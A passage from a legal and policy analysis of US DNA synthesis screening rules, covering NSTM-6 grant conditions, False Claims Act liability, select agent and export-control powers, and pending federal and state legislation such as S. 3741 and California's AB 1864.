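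To enforce the policy, Executive Order 14292 requires grant recipients to agree that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, under which MORSECORP settled over its security score. To prove a violation of the Act, the government must show that the recipient made a false claim for money, that the falsehood was material, and that the recipient knew the claim was false, deliberately avoided finding out, or was reckless.

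A recipient that loses a case owes triple damages plus a penalty for each false claim. In 2025, that penalty was between $14,308 and $28,619.

Suppose a university receives an NIH grant of $600,000 a year, paid quarterly. With each payment request, it certifies that its laboratory buys DNA only from certified suppliers. But the head of the laboratory knows that the staff spent $5,000 of the grant that year on DNA from a cheaper, uncertified supplier.

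The university's bill would depend mainly on how a court measured the damages. The university would owe triple damages plus four penalties totaling between $57,232 and $114,476. If the court counted only the $5,000 as the government's loss, triple damages would be $15,000, and the total bill would be roughly $72,000 to $129,000. If it counted the whole year's grant, triple damages would be $1.8 million, and the total would be roughly $1.86 million to $1.91 million.

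The higher figure has some precedent. In 2012 a federal appeals court in New York upheld damages of three times the full amount paid under an NIH training grant, because a medical school had not delivered the program it promised. The university in the example has a better defense, since the government received the research it paid for. A court would be more likely to count the whole grant if the university had won it by promising to follow a policy it never intended to follow.

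The government also could not rely solely on the word "material" in the grant terms, because the Supreme Court held in 2016 that such a label is relevant but not decisive. If NIH had learned of other laboratories' violations and kept paying them, the university could argue that NIH did not consider compliance essential.

Many False Claims Act cases start with an employee. A laboratory technician who noticed the purchase could sue on the government's behalf and keep up to 30% of the money recovered. Such suits have become less certain to proceed. Since September 2026, Justice Department lawyers have had to consider dismissing every whistleblower suit that the department declines to join, according to Jones Day's *DOJ Announces Significant Changes To Justice Manual* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Florida accepted the argument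 that whistleblower suits are unconstitutional, though most trial judges have rejected it.

The September changes also restrict how the department's lawyers can use agency guidance in court. That restriction might apply to a case that relied only on a White House policy document. Agencies can reduce the risk by writing each duty into the grant itself.

A DNA supplier that has never had a grant could also be sued under the False Claims Act. The act covers anyone who causes another person to submit a false claim, so a supplier that lied to get certified might be liable for its customers' false certifications.

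### Losing access to federal money

After a violation, a recipient can also lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal research money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. A large university would lose far more this way than through triple damages on one grant, because ineligibility could affect hundreds of laboratories that had done nothing wrong.

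Agencies may be reluctant to impose such a large penalty. Cutting off a university over one laboratory's purchase would stop medical research the government wants done. People and organizations facing exclusion from federal grants normally get notice and a chance to respond, and exclusion usually lasts no more than three years. For a small first violation, an agency would more likely make the university repay the money and improve its purchasing controls. The threat still gives university administrators a strong reason to keep laboratories from choosing their own suppliers.

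### Legal limits on grant conditions

An agency can attach a condition to a grant only if Congress has given it the authority to do so. The statutes behind NIH research grants are broad, and NIH's regulations have long let it add terms when it makes an award. But Congress can take that authority away. In 2025 a federal judge in Boston stopped NIH from capping its payments for universities' overhead costs at 15%, partly because Congress had used spending laws to bar such changes. Congress has not similarly barred grant conditions that require DNA screening.

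The condition must also be clear. The Supreme Court held in 1981 that a funding condition binds a state only if the state could have understood it when it accepted the money. Esvelt thinks some of the policy is vague. Many research universities belong to states, so they could use this ruling to challenge any term that vague. The ruling would also help them resist new duties that an agency tried to add to an existing grant. Agencies face less legal risk when they add duties to new awards and renewals.

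Courts also look at how closely the condition relates to the purpose of the money. In 1987 the Supreme Court let Congress withhold 5% of highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21, because the condition promoted safe travel. A rule about DNA that researchers buy with federal grants easily meets this test, but it would be harder to defend a rule that also covers DNA bought by a university's spin-off company with investors' money.

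The institution-wide penalty is the most open to challenge. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not threaten states with the loss of all their Medicaid funds for refusing to expand the program, because the threat left them no real choice. A state university might make the same argument about losing all its research money over one laboratory's order. The comparison is far from exact, since Medicaid made up more than a tenth of the average state's budget and the university would have broken a term it had accepted.

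A university that wanted to challenge both the cancellation of a grant and the policy behind it might have to sue in two courts. In an August 2025 interim order about canceled NIH grants, the Supreme Court indicated that claims over the cancellations belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the federal government, but it let a challenge to the underlying NIH guidance go ahead in federal district court.

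### The same order from two customers

Suppose that in November 2027 a university laboratory with an NIH grant orders a 1,500-nucleotide gene for vaccine research. The gene comes from a regulated bacterium.

The laboratory must use a certified supplier or it violates the terms of its grant. The supplier submits the sequence to a verified screener, which flags it and reports it to the federal authorities. The supplier then confirms who the customer is and why the laboratory needs the gene. If the answers are satisfactory, the supplier ships the DNA and keeps the record until at least November 2035. Otherwise, it refuses the order and reports its concerns.

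Now suppose a biotechnology company orders the same gene for the same purpose, using only its investors' money. NSTM-6 imposes no duties on the company, so it can buy from any supplier. If it chooses one that does not screen, the policy does not require anyone to check the sequence, verify the customer or keep a record.

The company's order may still get screened if it goes to a certified supplier. NTI writes that suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more to qualify, but also that suppliers with both federally funded and private customers are not required to screen the private ones. The two statements are consistent if "every order" means every order from a federally funded customer. Many suppliers will probably screen everyone anyway, because running two systems is awkward and they could lose their certification if they made a mistake. Esvelt hopes the policy will have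 this effect.

A company with a federal small-business research grant must follow the policy, as must a private laboratory that is a subrecipient of a university's grant. It is less clear whether the policy covers a university scientist whose project is funded entirely by a private foundation. The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA would cover that project because of the university's other grants. NTI describes the NSTM-6 duty as applying to recipients of federal funding rather than to particular projects, which suggests that the scientist would be covered here too. ARI had recommended covering entire institutions in this way.

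Suppliers that sell only to private customers have little reason to pay for screening. The policy, as quoted by NTI, calls for implementation that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI finds no mechanism for achieving this. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June 2026 open letter in which the leaders of several AI developers and DNA companies asked Congress for a universal requirement.

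Gronvall also objected that the policy applies only within the United States. It could still affect foreign suppliers, because those that want federally funded American customers will need certification. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to the American market may spread screening abroad without an international agreement. That incentive will be weak for foreign suppliers with few American customers.

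### Funding, guidance and revocation

NSTM-6 depends heavily on NIST, which has to write the standards, verify the screeners, maintain the list of sequences and test the suppliers. The policy makes these duties "subject to the availability of funding", and 王 reports that the government did not provide enough money for them. Endy doubted that NIST could count on the funding and noted how much the agency has to do in a short time. This is the most serious practical objection to the policy, because without NIST's work it would again depend on suppliers' own claims.

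Until NIST issues its standards, suppliers also lack the guidance that Ram found missing in October. Suppliers should eventually be able to use a NIST list and algorithm instead of each judging for themselves what a gene does. NIST will have to update both as scientists learn more and as AI produces designs unlike anything in the databases.

Esvelt expects the policy to add a great deal of work for universities' biosafety officers, who are already dealing with the government's July 2026 policy on gain-of-function research. That policy brought its own review, certification and monitoring duties, according to *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (Baer, 2026). Gronvall supports screening but regards it as one measure among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help in a natural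 pandemic.

A future president could weaken or withdraw NSTM-6 without asking Congress. The policy calls for a review at least every four years, but nothing prevents an earlier one. Existing grants would normally keep their terms until an agency amended them, while new grants could omit the requirement immediately. Suppliers that had paid for verified screening to attract federally funded customers would then lose that advantage over cheaper competitors.

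A policy can last without a statute. NIH kept and revised its recombinant DNA guidelines for decades, under presidents of both parties, using its own staff and budget. The DNA screening policy has been less stable so far. It has had two versions in 31 months, and much of the work on the second is assigned to an agency that may not have the money to do it.

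## Powers over DNA makers who serve private customers

NSTM-6 does not cover a company that buys DNA with its investors' money, or a supplier that sells only to such companies. Four older bodies of law apply whether or not anyone takes federal money: the select agent rules, the criminal laws on biological weapons, the government's powers over communicable disease, and export controls. Each covers some dangerous DNA, but none clearly lets an agency require suppliers to screen orders from American customers.

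### The select agent rules

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with white supremacist ties, bought plague bacteria by mail from a culture collection. Owning the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors charged him with fraud for lying on the order. In 1996 Congress told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to regulate transfers of dangerous pathogens, and after the anthrax letters of 2001 Congress extended regulation to their possession and use. HHS now regulates those that threaten people under 42 U.S.C. 262a, and the Department of Agriculture regulates those that threaten animals and plants under 7 U.S.C. 8401.

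The departments keep lists of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could pose a severe threat. Anyone who possesses, uses or transfers one must register, show a lawful purpose, secure the laboratory and submit staff to a federal background check. A registered laboratory can send an agent only to another registered laboratory, and only with advance approval. Civil penalties can reach $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organization, before inflation adjustments. A supplier commits a crime if it transfers an agent to someone it has reasonable cause to believe is unregistered.

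The HHS rules treat two kinds of synthetic DNA or RNA as select agents. One is genetic material that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, which in practice means a complete or nearly complete genome. The other is a sequence that encodes the toxic form of a listed toxin and can be expressed in cells or in a test tube.

Most genes from listed pathogens are therefore unregulated. The rules would not cover the 1,500-nucleotide bacterial gene in the earlier example unless it encoded a listed toxin. A buyer could also order a viral genome in pieces from several suppliers. The buyer would break the law by assembling them, but no supplier would have transferred a select agent.

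### Could the departments require screening on their own?

The best argument for acting without Congress is that HHS and the Department of Agriculture could widen these rules to require every supplier to screen orders. The statute uses the criminal code's definition of a biological agent, which includes any "bioengineered or synthesized component" of a microorganism that can cause disease. It also requires HHS to set up "safeguard and security measures to prevent access to such agents and toxins" for terrorism or other crimes. Screening orders is arguably such a measure, because someone who can buy a virus in pieces has a way to get the virus.

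The government could add that its rules have covered some synthetic DNA for many years. Under *Loper Bright*, judges can give weight to an interpretation that an agency adopted early and kept. A supplier also cannot obey the ban on unapproved transfers without knowing what it is making, so a duty to check arguably follows from the ban.

Opponents would answer that the statute regulates the possession, use and transfer of listed agents, so a supplier with no listed agent has nothing to register or safeguard. A component counts only if it can cause disease, which a 50-nucleotide fragment cannot do alone. Screening also means checking thousands of harmless orders to find a dangerous one. Issues in Science and Technology reported around 2010 that one early screener, Blue Heron Biotechnology, had flagged many pathogen sequences but found no customer with bad intentions.

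HHS could try to avoid the problem by listing every gene from a dangerous pathogen as a select agent. Vaccine laboratories would then need registration and background checks to handle fragments that cannot infect anyone. The government at first kept the SARS virus itself off the list because listing it could have slowed public health research.

The departments' past restraint would also count against them. In December 2006 a federal advisory board recommended that the government require providers to screen, but officials chose voluntary guidance. In the 2026 tariff case, Chief Justice Roberts and two other justices treated decades of non-use as evidence against the power the president claimed. That argument is weaker here because officials in the 2000s worried about hindering research, putting American suppliers at a disadvantage and writing fixed rules for a changing technology. Those would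 be reasons not to require screening whether or not the departments had the power to do so.

In July 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which wants mandatory screening, called for "clearer congressional authorization" to regulate DNA synthesis, including benchtop machines, under the two select agent statutes or a similar law. It did not urge the departments to act without Congress. The word "clearer" implies that some authority may already exist, but ARI called the authorization essential and noted that Executive Order 14292 itself required legislative proposals within 180 days.

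The opponents' reading of the law is the better one when applied to a general screening rule. A narrower rule that required suppliers to check each order for the genomes and toxin genes the regulations already cover would have a fair chance in court. It would apply to orders from private customers, and suppliers could no longer avoid blame by not checking. However, it would miss split orders and most individual genes, and it would not cover makers of benchtop synthesizers, because they sell a machine and do not transfer an agent.

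### Biological weapons and smallpox offences

Under 18 U.S.C. 175, anyone who knowingly makes, acquires or possesses a biological agent or toxin for use as a weapon can go to prison for life. Knowingly possessing one without a reasonable peaceful purpose carries up to ten years in prison. A related section lets the government ask a court to stop such conduct before anyone is hurt.

These offences cover a private buyer who orders DNA to build a weapon, at least once the buyer has something that counts as an agent or has done enough to be guilty of an attempt. They do little about a careless supplier, because they require the supplier to act "knowingly". That requirement protects a company that filled an order without asking questions, and a supplier that skips screening will know less about its orders than one that screens.

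The smallpox law, 18 U.S.C. 175c, is stricter. It forbids anyone to knowingly synthesize, acquire or possess the variola virus, which causes smallpox, without authority from HHS. The minimum sentence is 25 years, and prosecutors need not prove that the person planned to use the virus as a weapon. The law's definition of variola virus includes derivatives that contain more than 85% of the virus's gene sequence. The fragment that *The Guardian* bought in 2006 had 78 letters, roughly 0.04% of the genome's total of about 186,000.

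### Powers over communicable disease

Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act of 1944 lets HHS make regulations it judges necessary to stop communicable diseases from entering the country or spreading between states. It lists inspection, disinfection, the destruction of infected animals or articles, "and other measures".

HHS has used this section to regulate ordinary businesses. The Food and Drug Administration has relied on it since 1975 to ban most sales of small pet turtles, which carry salmonella, and also uses it to make tissue banks screen donors for infections such as HIV. The tissue rule is the closer precedent because it requires private companies to check a product's origin before they ship it. The government could argue that DNA screening is a similar check for viruses that someone might build.

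The Supreme Court narrowed section 361 in August 2021, when it let a lower court's ruling against a federal eviction ban take effect. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had reasoned that evicted tenants would move in with others or cross state lines and spread COVID-19. Six justices said that the measures Congress listed work by "identifying, isolating, and destroying the disease itself", while the link between evictions and infection was much less direct. They also objected that the ban covered at least 80% of the country.

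A screening rule would be far smaller than the eviction ban and more closely related to disease, so the major questions doctrine would be less of a threat. The indirect link to infection would still be a problem, because a gene fragment can infect someone only if a customer assembles a working pathogen and releases it, whereas a turtle or a tissue graft can infect someone on arrival. HHS would be regulating the chance of a future crime, and nothing in section 361's list resembles that. The power is more useful at the border, where HHS already requires permits to import infectious agents.

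### Export controls on genes and machines

The Commerce Department comes closest to making suppliers screen private customers' orders, but only when the customer is abroad. Its export control list covers "genetic elements", including chemically synthesized ones. It covers any gene specific to a listed virus, but a gene specific to a listed bacterium is covered only if it is a significant hazard or could make an organism more harmful.

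Exporters need a licence to send these genes to most countries outside the Australia Group, an informal forum of about 40 governments that coordinate such controls. In practice, suppliers have to examine foreign orders to know which ones need a licence. For example, a supplier may need one to send a viral gene to a vaccine company in Brazil. Orders shipped within the United States do not need an export licence, even if the supplier does not know the customer.

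The list also covers automated synthesizers designed to make continuous stretches of more than 1,500 nucleotides with an error rate below 5% in a single run. Many benchtop machines make shorter pieces and fall outside that entry. As with AI models, a sale between Americans is not an export. The deemed-export rule also adds little, because it covers technology and source code, and a tube of DNA is a physical product.

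### What the Senate bill would add

The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, S. 3741, shows what an agency would need from Congress. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 January. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules.

| Subject | What S. 3741 would do | Nearest existing power |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Cover companies that make and sell DNA or RNA, or sell synthesis machines, to anyone in the United States | Select agent rules, for whole viral genomes and toxin genes |
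| Orders | Require screening against a Commerce list, with a shared system to detect split orders | Export controls, for foreign orders |
| Customers | Require suppliers to verify identity and legitimacy | Select agent registration |
| Checks on suppliers | Set up audits and test orders at random intervals | NSTM-6, for suppliers that want federally funded customers |
| Buyers with federal money | Limit them to compliant suppliers, whatever their field | NSTM-6, for life sciences funding |
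| Penalties | Let the attorney general seek an injunction and up to $500,000 from a person or $750,000 from a company | Select agent penalties of up to $250,000 and $500,000 |

The bill would also exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks, let suppliers speed up orders from universities with good records, and make Commerce review its rules at least every two years.

The bill sets no period for keeping records and does not require suppliers to report suspicious orders to the FBI. It covers only sales to people in the United States, so export controls would still govern an American supplier's foreign sales. A company that only resells DNA appears to fall outside the definition. The enforcement clause also refers to a grace period in a paragraph that does not exist, an error the sponsors could easily fix.

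Another part of the bill would give the White House science office 90 days to list every federal biosecurity power, which agency holds it and where the gaps are. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, welcomed this because the country lacks clear, accountable oversight of biological risks. In September 2026, two House Republican chairmen asked three research agencies for similar information, including what new authorities they needed, according to National Law Review's *House Bill Seeks Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security* (2026).

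### Where the bills stand

S. 3741 was still in the Senate Commerce Committee in early June (PolicySoup, *S. 3741*, 2026). H.R. 10197, a House bill on the security of DNA synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce, was introduced on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197*, 2026). On 12 November NTI asked the sponsors to merge the two bills and aim to pass the combined bill early in the next Congress. It wants that bill to cover resellers and sales to foreign customers, and to have NIST test screening software against AI-designed sequences. Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

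A milder bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), H.R. 3029, has got further, and House leaders scheduled it for a vote in the week of 20 July. It would have NIST support screening standards. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* says the bill "strengthens biosecurity without regulation". The bill would help NIST, which NSTM-6 depends on, but would not oblige any supplier to use the standards.

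California Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1864 on 30 September 2026, and it will probably take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for new California laws. The chaptered text in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026) forbids suppliers and makers of benchtop synthesizers to produce in California, or sell to customers there, unless they follow the 2024 federal framework and publicly attest that they do. The law makes mandatory everything the framework says companies "should" do. Only the state attorney general can sue, for up to $5,000 a day.

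If the biotechnology company in the earlier example were in San Diego, its supplier would have to screen the order even though no federal money was involved. But the law still relies on the supplier's own attestation. It also uses the framework as it stood in September 2024, which the White House replaced with NSTM-6 five weeks after the governor signed the law. The framework's provisions due in October 2026, such as screening down to 50 nucleotides, will bind suppliers in California from 13 October 2027, within days of NSTM-6 taking full effect. A supplier that serves both markets will then have to follow two sets of rules.

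Other states may add more requirements. A similar bill in New York passed the Assembly in March 2026 and went to a Senate committee, according to PRIA's *Relates to the operation of gene synthesis providers and manufacturers* (2026). S. 3741 would replace voluntary federal guidelines but has no clause overriding state laws, so passing it would not by itself give suppliers a single national standard.

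### Why suppliers are asking for rules

DNA companies mostly want a mandate because they already pay for screening and some of their competitors don't. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, which Gammack wrote as a supplier, says that screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning away a sale that a less careful company may win. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) reports that in recent tests several American companies shipped fragments of select agent viruses to home addresses without asking questions. A scandal at one of them could damage trust in the whole industry and lead to harsher rules.

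The open letter of 3 June 2026, organized by the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, brought AI executives, life scientists and former White House officials into the campaign. The letter, reprinted in Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News, asks for record-keeping as well as screening, because investigators may need to trace a threat built from sequences that each looked harmless. S. 3741 does not expressly require record-keeping. The letter calls the evidence on AI's present effect on biological threats "genuinely mixed" but argues that the case for screening does not depend on it. It is addressed to legislators and encourages states to act under existing federal or industry guidelines.

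### Cost, privacy, capture and foreign suppliers

In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) cite a British analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening, and they expect broadly similar results in the United States. Such estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how likely a rare disaster is and how much of that risk screening removes. The costs are easier to judge. ARI considers them modest, but small suppliers have fewer orders over which to spread the cost of expert reviewers.

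Privacy is a harder problem, because a drug company's DNA orders can reveal what it is developing, and keeping records for years would leave more data to be stolen. Catching a buyer who splits an order among suppliers requires someone to compare orders across the industry. S. 3741 would shield customer information from public records requests and calls for a "privacy-preserving" system, but leaves its design to Commerce. ARI suggests cryptographic methods that could find patterns without showing suppliers each other's customers.

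Regulatory capture, where an industry's leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves, is a reasonable worry in a market this concentrated. The founders of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium wrote their protocol in private, and smaller firms feared that nobody would consider their interests. Capture could also produce weak rules. In 2009 two of the largest suppliers proposed replacing human reviewers with a cheaper automatic check, but they backed down after others objected that it would catch less. Hovde and colleagues argue that uniform standards and free screening tools make it harder for large companies to shut out small ones. Random test orders and standards written by NIST would probably do more to stop large companies from weakening the rules.

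Officials in the 2000s feared that binding rules would send customers to foreign suppliers. S. 3741 addresses this by covering anyone who sells to people in the United States, wherever the DNA is made. In *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, Franz (2026) expects Chinese companies to comply to keep their access to what she calls the world's largest synthesis market. That is plausible for a large exporter, but an American court would have little power over a small foreign supplier that has no American assets and mails DNA in plain packages.

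Screening rules would not settle concerns about who owns a supplier. A House committee on China has repeatedly raised concerns about GenScript, according to Idaho Business Review's *US lawmakers introduce bill to screen sales of potentially dangerous synthetic DNA* (2026), although GenScript helped found the consortium and agreed to its screening protocol. The president has more power to act alone against foreign suppliers than against domestic ones. Under IEEPA, he could declare an emergency and forbid Americans to buy from a foreign DNA company, whether or not the buyers take federal money.
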